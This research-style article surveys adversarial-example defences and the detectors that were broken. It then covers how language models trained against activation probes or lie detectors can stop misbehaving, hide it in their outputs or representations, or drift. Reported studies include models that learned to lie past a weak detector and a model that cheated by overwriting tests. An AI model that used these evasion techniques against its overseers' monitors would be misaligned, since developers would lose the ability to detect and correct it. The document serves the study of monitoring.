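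Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which had overstated robustness, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Others had already broken most of these defences, but the test also led to new breaks. The evaluation in "Get Fooled for the Right Reason" scored 0.04, meaning that the attack missed the planted examples for 96% of pictures, because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After the researchers fixed the error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

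A defence that includes a detector needs two versions of the test, because an attack might fool the classifier while ignoring the detector. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones that the detector accepts. In the inverted version, they are ones that the detector rejects, and the attack must find those instead. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but is unlikely to pass both. For one detector, the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that also matched the features of a normal picture. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

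Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the designers had set the attack to move the model away from its predicted label instead of the correct label, so the attack sometimes corrected pictures that the model had already got wrong. The test could not expose this error because the modified network classifies every original picture correctly. In the other, random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

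The test can also fail an attack that is strong enough to break a defence. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these thirteen defences still scored below 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues infer that even stronger attacks may exist. They treat a pass as necessary for a trustworthy evaluation. An attack that finds a planted example can work on a network with the same features, but the real adversarial examples may be harder to find.

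### Adversarial training with strong attacks

Adversarial training with an iterative attack held up under these tests. Athalye and colleagues noted that Mądry and colleagues' original evaluation had already tested for all the warning signs. AutoAttack later reduced the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained by that method from 47.04% to 44.04%, while several other defences lost 30 points or more. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that, among defences without a mathematical guarantee, only adversarial training and its variants had still not been circumvented.

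Researchers also use the tests to check newer forms of adversarial training for learned masking. In November 2026, Pan ran the full AutoAttack on networks trained with a one-step attack and a safeguard against collapse. Square Attack and FAB found no adversarial examples that the two versions of Auto-PGD had missed. Pan calls this consistent with the absence of gradient masking, which is the strongest conclusion that agreement between attacks can support.

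Even a well-tested training method can mask gradients under some settings. Talluri reports that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, does so under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight it gives to robustness.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer for a particular picture. For example, the toy cat-and-dog classifier's score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, so changing each pixel by at most ε can lower the score by at most 5ε. The cat picture has a score of 0.3, so the answer cannot change if ε is below 0.06. Gradient masking doesn't affect the proof, because the proof covers every change within the limit and doesn't depend on an attack finding the harmful ones.

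A program called a verifier calculates how far a deep network's logits can move. An exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so verifiers often use bounds that are wider than the true range. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under an attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

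Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very close. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The proof limits the share of images for which AutoAttack missed adversarial examples to at most 0.64%, a limit that further attacks could not have established.

Robustness is much harder to guarantee for more complicated pictures. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses limits of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST digits, but 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and only 1/255 for the more varied pictures of TinyImageNet. A limit of 2/255 allows each pixel value to change by less than 1% of its full range. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences had not yet matched the robustness of adversarial training. The proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and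 Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Image robustness in 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank classifiers. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, whose robust accuracy averaged 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method in Croce and Hein's tests.

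That model is an adversarially trained network with an added component from *MeanSparse* (2024), which removes small variations in the network's internal features around their average values. The component has no gradient where it removes these variations, so it could obstruct an attack as well as make the model more robust. The last few points of the record are therefore less certain than a figure for adversarial training alone.

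Most of the record accuracy can be reached without that component, however. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack using adversarial training without it. They trained a large network on a mixture of real pictures and 50 million generated ones. In a smaller experiment, accuracy under PGD rose from 56.85% with only the original training pictures to 73.77% when 90% were generated. Much of the progress since 2018 has thus come from using the same basic method with more data and larger networks.

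Robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The model with 75.28% robust accuracy classifies 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Larger photographs remain harder, and the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's analysis average 46.69% robust accuracy even at the smaller limit of 4/255. These robustness figures cover only one kind of change. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, and accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

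Commercial systems that interpret images are vulnerable too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and submitted the altered pictures to commercial models whose parameters they had no access to, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify a person or accept a sexual image they should have rejected, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. Zhang and colleagues used only techniques known for years, and they describe the robustness of AI vision as "still largely unsolved".

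## What it means to hide from a detector

Some image researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. This looked easier, because a detector only has to flag a picture as adversarial, not identify what it shows. Several of these detectors take a classifier's activations as input, as a probe does, so they are the closest thing in image research to an internal monitor.

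### Detectors of adversarial images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know the detector existed. An attacker with full access could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a substantial amount, but only on simple pictures.

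Metzen and colleagues built the detector most like a probe, a small network trained on the activations of a classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of the examples made with FGSM and another simple attack. Carlini and Wagner trained their own versions and tested them against a stronger attack, made without knowledge of the detector. Their best version caught 81% of those examples and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

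To evade it on purpose, they joined the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra category, "adversarial", whose logit is

(z_D + 1) · max over j of zⱼ

Here zⱼ are the classifier's logits and z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags a picture. If the largest ordinary logit is 5 and z_D is 0.2, the logit for the extra category, "adversarial", is 6, so the joined network chooses that label; if z_D is −0.2, the logit is 4 and the network chooses an ordinary label. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on the joined network, aiming for a wrong label other than "adversarial". This attack defeated the detector completely. The average distance to an adversarial example rose by 34%, but the changes were still invisible.

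Some detectors relied on a side effect of existing attacks. One measured how much a picture varied in directions in which normal pictures hardly vary. It worked on MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST digits and which attacks brightened slightly. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border, the detector's measurements did not differ between normal and attacked pictures. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border pixels alone. A probe that detects a correlate of deception has the same weakness, because a model may be able to deceive without producing the correlate.

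The hardest detector to evade switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the answer varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples made with the extra-category attack. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack's loss to require the same wrong label from many randomly altered copies of the network, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed image changes about five times larger than usual, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

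### LID and AmI

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a detector based on how a picture's activations sit among those of normal pictures. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates the number of dimensions that the data occupy around a point:

LID = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. At distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The estimate is higher in the second case because a space with many dimensions has far more room at a distance from a point than close to it, so the neighbours bunch together at the outer edge.

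Adversarial examples had higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than normal pictures, especially in later layers. On CIFAR-10, a detector that combined the LID values from all layers scored 98.9% AUROC against a strong attack. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalised high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and the detector caught every attempt. The attack had no limit on the size of the change, so its complete failure suggested that the attack was broken. Athalye and colleagues found that it failed because a picture's nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the picture, so a gradient computed for the current neighbours points in the wrong direction. They evaded the detector without using LID's gradient, by building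 adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. Ma and colleagues had told them that they did not intend LID as a defence. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the detector also failed on examples transferred from another network.

AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", is a detector based on an analysis of what a face-recognition network's neurons do. It identifies important neurons, makes a copy of the network in which those neurons have a stronger effect, and rejects any picture on which the two networks disagree. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) shows that it is not robust. Carlini attacked only the original network, building high-confidence examples for randomly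 chosen wrong labels until the copy happened to give the same wrong answer. This took a median of 25 attempts and worked on every picture, so AmI caught 0% of the final examples, while it rejected 9.9% of ordinary pictures.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) objects that Carlini's test counted only missed attacks. It reports that AmI still works against Carlini's attack with a different setting, but that AmI is very sensitive to its settings. This is a weak defence of AmI, because Carlini's attack was designed without regard to the detector. A retuned AmI would also have to withstand an attack designed to evade it.

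### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt such detectors. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject a picture. The detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every change of up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's.

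The new classifier runs the detector on the picture and uses the detector's label if the detector accepts it. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the original for one that the detector accepts and uses that picture's label.

Suppose a picture is a single number, the original cat picture is at 0, and the detector is robust at distance 1. An attacker moves the picture to 0.5 and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 1 and is certain to find a picture that the detector accepts, because the original at 0 lies in that range. Any accepted picture there is within 1 of the original, so the detector must label it "cat". Likewise, in the general proof, the attack moves the picture by at most ε/2 and the search moves it by at most another ε/2, so the result is still within ε of the original.

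The proof assumes that distances obey the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that this assumption fails for the usual way of measuring stickers placed on a picture. The search may also take an impractical amount of computation, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. It also doesn't show that robust detection is impossible.

The theorem is useful for judging claims about detectors. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned this. The claims could still be true if unlimited computation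 at test time made classifiers much more robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computation does.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. A certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### Changing the weights instead of the input

An attacker trying to evade an image detector can change only the image, not the networks, whereas training a language model against a monitor changes the model's weights. Tramèr's theorem does not carry over to this case, because it needs a set of inputs within some distance of an original that all share its correct label. The KL penalty cannot serve as that distance, since KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. The penalty also depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it does not directly limit changes to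 the activations.

Monitored training can evade a fixed detector in more ways than an image attacker can, because the attacker can produce only activations that some permitted image causes, while training can change which activations go with which behaviour.

Two other differences favour the developer. First, a language model can earn a low score from the monitor through removal, by actually behaving better. An image attack has no equivalent, because it succeeds only if the picture fools the classifier. Second, once monitored training ends, the developer can train a new probe on the finished model, which has had no training against that probe. An image detector has to withstand inputs that attackers design after its release.

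### Four outcomes

Training a language model against a monitor can have four outcomes. The misbehaviour may stop (removal). The model may switch to misbehaviour that the monitor misses, such as leaving out an important fact instead of lying outright (hiding in the output). It may give the same deceptive answers as before but produce them with different activations (hiding in the representation). Or its activations may change for reasons unrelated to the monitor, so that a probe that reads them becomes unreliable even though nothing rewarded evading it (drift).

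To see how these outcomes differ, suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. Honest answers have activations (0, 1) and outright lies have (2, 1). The probe computes a₁ − 1, which is −1 for honest answers and 1 for lies, and flags positive scores. The next layer computes 2a₁ − a₂, which is −1 for honest answers and 3 for lies. If this value is positive, the model writes the false statement.

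Suppose training rotates the activations by a quarter turn, so that (a₁, a₂) becomes (−a₂, a₁). Honest answers move to (−1, 0) and lies to (−1, 2). Training also changes the next layer's weights from (2, −1) to (1, 2), so that it computes a₁ + 2a₂, which is still −1 for honest answers and 3 for lies. The model gives exactly the same answers, so the rotation adds nothing to the KL penalty. But the old probe now scores every answer −2 and flags nothing. A new probe that computes a₂ − 1 separates the two groups perfectly.

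The same compensation works in any number of dimensions. If R is the rotation and W is the next layer's weight matrix, the new weights are WR⁻¹, and

(WR⁻¹)(Ra) = Wa

In a real language model, many later layers read the same activations, and all of them would have to compensate for a rotation. Training is unlikely to produce an exact rotation, but to evade the probe it only has to move the activations of lies past the probe's threshold while keeping them usable by the later layers.

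With removal, by contrast, prompts in the example that used to produce (2, 1) now produce (0, 1), and the model answers honestly. The old probe is still accurate, so if a tester instructs the model to lie and the model's activations return to (2, 1), the probe flags the lie.

As an example of hiding in the output, suppose another part of the next layer computes a₂ − 2, and a positive value makes the model leave out a fact the user needs. Training could move the activations from (2, 1) to (0, 3). The model would then omit the fact instead of lying, and the probe would score these answers −1, the same as honest ones. Retraining the probe helps only if the developer knows what to look for, because a new probe trained on honest answers and outright lies would learn the old rule again and miss the omissions.

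| Outcome | Answer to a prompt that used to produce a lie | Activations | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Honest | (0, 1) | Correctly silent | Correctly silent |
| Hiding in the output | Misleading omission | (0, 3) | Misses it | Catches it only if trained on omissions |
| Hiding in the representation | Lie | (−1, 2) | Misses it | Catches it |
| Drift | Lie | (−1, 2) | Misses it | Catches it |

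Drift and hiding in the representation differ only in their cause, so they look identical in the finished model. To tell them apart, a developer has to repeat the training without the monitor's score. If the probe fails just as badly in that run, drift alone is enough to explain the failure.

### The obscurity of a monitor

For a model θ and a monitor m, the obscurity that Uesato and colleagues defined for image attacks becomes

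Obscurity(θ, m) = Misbehaviour(θ) − Detected(θ, m)

The first term is the share of all answers in which the model misbehaves. The second is the share in which it misbehaves and the monitor flags it, so false alarms do not count. If the misbehaviour rate is p and the monitor's true positive rate is t, the obscurity is p(1 − t).

In the first section's example, the model deceived in 40% of its answers before training and the monitor caught 95% of those, so the obscurity was 2 percentage points. Suppose training halves the deception to 20% of answers and the monitor's true positive rate falls to 50%. The detected rate drops 28 points, from 38% to 10%, but only 20 of those points are removal, and the other 8 come from obscurity rising from 2 points to 10. Any fall in the detected rate can be split this way into a fall in misbehaviour and a rise in obscurity, so one training run can both remove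 some misbehaviour and hide some of the rest.

The true rate is harder to establish for a monitor than for an image attack. Anyone can confirm that an adversarial example succeeded by comparing the classifier's answer with the correct label, but with a monitor, someone has to judge whether each answer is deceptive. Reviewers can set a lower bound by checking the answers that a new probe flags. If they confirm lies in 30% of answers and the old probe had caught lies in 2%, the old probe's obscurity is at least 28 percentage points. The bound leaves out any deception that the new probe or the reviewers miss.

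### Fixed and updated probes in language models

Hiding in the representation also happens in real language models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which was never trained to refuse. The researchers had each model write answers, scored its activations with a probe for harmfulness, and updated its weights using gradients computed through the probe. A KL penalty kept the model close to the original on harmless requests.

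When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but a separate judge still rated the answers' average harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes trained from scratch could still detect the harmfulness, so the activations had moved across the old probe's boundary without losing that information.

The result changed when the researchers kept retraining the probe on the current model's activations. Harmfulness fell substantially, and new linear probes still separated harmful from harmless text about as well as they did in the original models (AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89). This is evidence that the training removed the harmful behaviour rather than hiding it, because a separate judge measured the behaviour and later probes could still find the information.

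However, the models explicitly refused in at most 1% of answers at the selected stage of training. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled. The training signal penalised only activations that looked harmful, so it didn't specify what the model should do instead.

### Probes that go stale without pressure

Ordinary updates can also break a probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fixed probes lost accuracy after routine fine-tuning and that retrained probes recovered most of the loss. Fine-tuning on privacy did the most harm to probes for private information, so drift can be worst for the property that a developer is both training and monitoring. A comparison run therefore has to train the same behaviour by other means, because fine-tuning on an unrelated task could underestimate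 the drift.

A small amount of fine-tuning can make probes less effective. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 examples of refusals lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 8.1 points. Storing the weights at lower precision, without fine-tuning, did not cause a comparable drop.

The same paper tests a kind of probe that depends less on absolute directions. It describes each activation by its angles to the activations of reference examples. In the two-dimensional example, the angle between an honest answer and a lie is about 63 degrees both before and after the rotation, so a probe that used only such angles would still work. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the version with one shared set of references lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average after refusal training.

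Real drift is more complicated than a rotation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing them in some directions. The paper also describes a separate failure in which newly trained probes lost accuracy because the model's training had destroyed the information. If a new probe fails, a developer should therefore not assume that the information is hidden, because it may be gone.

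### Text encoders trained against an adversary

Researchers had seen a model hide information from a detector in training well before anyone trained large language models against probes. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted a text classifier that ignored its authors' race, gender and age. They used an encoder, a network that turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and trained two classifiers on its output. One predicted something harmless, such as whether the tweet was positive or negative. The other, the adversary, predicted the protected attribute. The training had two opposed objectives:

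adversary: minimise L_attribute

encoder and main classifier: minimise L_task − L_attribute

The encoder learned to help the main classifier and make the adversary fail. The adversary kept learning throughout, so it was more like a probe that a developer keeps updating than a fixed probe.

In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, yet it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. The figure was 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the training.

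| Main task and protected attribute | New classifier's accuracy, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier's accuracy, encoder trained with an adversary | Lead over the training adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points |
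| Whether the tweet mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points |

The adversary removed some of the information, since accuracy fell in all four experiments. But for gender and age it fell by only about two points, even though the adversary's own accuracy was close to chance. A developer who watched only the adversary would have concluded that nearly all the information was gone.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, gave the adversary more weight, and restarted it from random weights at intervals. They also trained several adversaries at once. With five, the new classifier's accuracy on race fell to 54.8%, but with ten the model no longer learned the main task. Some changes helped in some experiments, but none stopped the leak completely. They concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that a separately trained classifier has to check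 it.

They did not fully explain the gap. New classifiers recovered the attributes even from the training tweets, which ruled out the explanation that the encoder had failed only on new tweets. The tweets from which the new classifiers most reliably identified the author's race contained rarer words, which the encoder had fewer chances to adjust. Another plausible reason is that the adversary had to keep up with a changing encoder, whereas the new classifiers could train on a fixed one. A probe that a developer trains after monitored training has finished would have the same advantage.

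These encoders had little need for the information they kept, because the researchers had balanced the data so that race, gender and age did not help with the main task. But a language model that still lies and hides this from a probe must keep some signal that leads its later layers to write the false statement. A new probe is therefore more likely to find that signal, although it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

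### What concept erasure can guarantee

Later researchers looked for ways to provably erase a concept from a model's activations. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) calls a concept guarded if no classifier from a specified family can predict it from the activations, so the guarantee depends on the family. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for guarding a concept against every linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible on average. After this erasure, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best classifier that gives every example the same prediction.

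Erasing information about a behaviour can leave the behaviour in place. In the unrotated two-dimensional example, if lies and honest answers are equally common, LEACE replaces a₁ with its average value, 1, and leaves a₂ alone. Every answer now has activations (1, 1), and no probe on that layer can tell a lie from an honest answer. But the next layer computes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the model lies every time. Concept erasure is meant to remove the information, but a developer who wants to keep monitoring a model wants the information to stay and the behaviour to stop.

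Linear guardedness also does not rule out detection by other methods. Suppose lies have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and honest answers have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than a constant guess. The product a₁ · a₂ still separates them perfectly, since it is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear classifiers may recover a linearly guarded concept for this reason, and that the guarantee covers the data used to fit the eraser but may not hold on new data. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that even a linear model's predictions can together reveal the concept when the model sorts examples into more than two categories.

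Guarding against nonlinear classifiers is harder. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier attempts to train against nonlinear adversaries as often incomplete and sometimes unstable, much as Elazar and Goldberg had found. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing methods remained vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. The paper's own method resists them by removing the concept gradually, but the activations become somewhat less useful for other tasks. This loss was smaller for more capable models, whose activations keep different concepts more separate.

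If a similar separation makes it easier for a language model to hide a signal from nonlinear probes, more capable models may be harder to check by retraining the probe. Nobody has tested this with erasure methods, which change the activations deliberately, whereas in monitored training such a change would have to arise on its own. A developer whose new linear probe finds nothing still has to test the model's behaviour directly, because the signal could have been removed or could be readable only by a nonlinear probe.

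## What happened when language models were trained with a lie detector

Training does not always produce a model that hides from a probe, even though such a model is easy to construct in theory. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers used a lie detector to influence a model's training and then measured how often the trained model lied. Cundy and Gleave ran the first large set of these experiments in 2025, and a follow-up in 2026 extended them to much larger models.

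### A detector used only for labelling

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each has background facts for the assistant, a user's question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, an internal log records that a faulty filter led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

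The researchers used 5% of the conversations to train a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study. They kept another 5% for the final tests and used the remaining 90% for preference learning. The probe's AUROC was 0.993. They could choose its true positive rate by moving its threshold, but catching more than 99% of the lies meant flagging over 10% of the honest answers.

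They then simulated two labellers. A cheap one prefers a lie to the truth, while an expensive one reviews every answer that the detector flags and prefers the truth. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rewards into preferences, so an undetected lie beats the truth with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%. A detected lie beats it with probability σ(−1 − 1), or 12%. (The original paper gives 5%, which the follow-up corrects.)

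Cundy and Gleave first trained the model on the preferred answers to produce a reference model. They then continued training with either DPO, which learns off-policy from the answers in the dataset, or GRPO, which learns on-policy from the model's own answers. With GRPO, the model wrote eight answers per question, and a reward model trained on the labels scored them.

In training, the lie detector read only the original model's activations on answers in the dataset. During GRPO, the reward depended on the text of the new answers, so the model could not raise its reward by rearranging its activations. It could hide only by telling lies that the fixed detector would miss. Tramèr and colleagues had tried the same decoupling with image classifiers. Because of it, the experiment cannot show whether a model would learn to hide lies by rearranging its activations.

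To test a trained model, the researchers ran its answers through the original model and applied the probe there. Separately, they used GPT-4o to label each answer as deceptive if it directly contradicted the background facts. These labels agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

### How often the trained models lied

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers. After training with GRPO, models were mostly honest if the detector caught more than 90% of the lies in the dataset (its true positive rate), but they lied in more than 85% of their answers if it caught less than about 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the true positive rate fell, but it stayed under 25% at realistic rates.

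The labels alone do not explain this difference. If t is the true positive rate, the share of pairs in which the label favours the lie is about 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t. The table compares that share, calculated from the corrected odds, with how three models behaved when Cundy and Gleave examined each on 100 questions.

| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Labels that favour the lie | Lies in the trained model's answers |
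|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The DPO model lied in a somewhat smaller share of its answers than the share of labels that favoured lying. The GRPO model trained with the weak detector lied in nearly every answer, although most labels favoured the truth. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model in GRPO training gets separate feedback on each answer it tries.

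A stronger KL penalty made GRPO-trained models more honest. When the lie detector's true positive rate was about 70%, undetected lies made up around 90% of answers if the penalty's coefficient β was below 0.05, and the rate fell steeply as β rose. Those weakly penalised models also gave increasingly formulaic answers. The penalty made much less difference when the detector's true positive rate was about 90%. With a detector of that strength, DPO-trained models lied in fewer than 10% of answers at every β the researchers tried.

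The penalty promotes honesty here because the reference model was mostly honest. If the reference model were deceptive, the penalty would keep the trained model just as close to it.

The detector's scores still carried information about the models that had learned to lie. Nearly all the answers from the GRPO model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used in labelling, so the detector would have passed them, but many scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset. A developer could have caught many of these lies by lowering the threshold, though this would also have raised more false alarms. The DPO model's scores were also higher than those of truthful answers, but a lower threshold would have worked badly for that model because 85% of its answers were honest.

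### What indiscriminate lying would earn

The rewards make it possible to check whether the lying models had learned anything about the detector. Suppose a model lies indiscriminately, so that the detector catches its lies as often as it catches those in the dataset. The average reward for a lie is then

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

and the truth always earns 1. Lying pays only if 2 − 3t is greater than 1, which means that t must be below one third. Cundy and Gleave give the formula for the average reward but not this break-even point, which is a further calculation from their numbers.

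At a true positive rate of 75%, a model that lied indiscriminately would get an average reward of −0.25 per lie, far less than for telling the truth. Yet the models switched to lying at about that rate. Different passages of the paper put the switch at roughly 75%, 70% and 60%, all well above one third. For lying to earn more than the truth at those rates, the detector had to miss at least two thirds of the lies the models told, and it missed nearly all of them.

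GRPO maximises the reward model's predictions rather than the actual rewards, so the break-even point might have been different in practice. But a reward model that couldn't tell detected lies from undetected ones would favour lying only if more than half of the labels favoured it, which requires a true positive rate below about 38%. The KL penalty doesn't explain the switch either, because it discourages lying in a model that starts out mostly honest.

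The reward model had evidently learned which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave also tested a second version of the reward model that learned from the exact rewards instead of from preferences. When the detector's true positive rate was around 60%, this version identified about 70% of undetected lies and 80% of detected ones. When the rate was close to 100%, it identified almost no undetected lies, because the training data contained so few. Language models trained with this version became honest only when the detector's true positive rate rose above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary version.

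In a later experiment, Wong, Engels and Nanda (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by overwriting the tests. They used monitors to penalise cheating. Some monitors were real, and others were simulated by reversing the correct verdict at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, so their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn.

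When the simulated monitor's errors were random, the trained model performed as a calculation of expected reward predicted. Under the 90%-accurate monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real probes and language-model judges that had matched or exceeded their accuracy before training. Wong, Engels and Nanda conclude that making a monitor's errors harder to exploit may matter more than making it more accurate.

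The same formula shows why developers might use a lie detector despite the risk. Cundy and Gleave consider a dataset of 120,000 answers, 10% of them lies, and a cheap detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers. Training the detector and reviewing everything it flags takes about 18,000 expensive labels. If reviewers checked 18,000 answers at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and lying would earn an average reward of about 1.5. With the detector, lying earns an average of −0.4, as long as the model doesn't learn to fool the detector.

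### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models could do better because their activations separate lies from truthful answers more cleanly, which improves the detector. But they could also do worse, because a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model. They also used a stricter judge, which counted misleading omissions as deception.

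With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The downward trend was robust in the Llama family when the true positive rate was at least 80%. The Qwen results were similar but noisier. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting for the largest model. They also found that deception changed more gradually with the true positive rate than Cundy and Gleave had found, so the sharp switch near 75% may depend on training details.

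Part of the improvement came from larger models being more honest to begin with. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a model's final rate of undetected deception depended on its reference model's rate and on how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies. In most of their experiments, the two factors mattered about equally. With weaker detectors, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies, but the greater honesty of the larger reference models outweighed it. The trend is encouraging for developers who want to use such detectors on large models, but it doesn't show that large models are less able to exploit a detector's mistakes.

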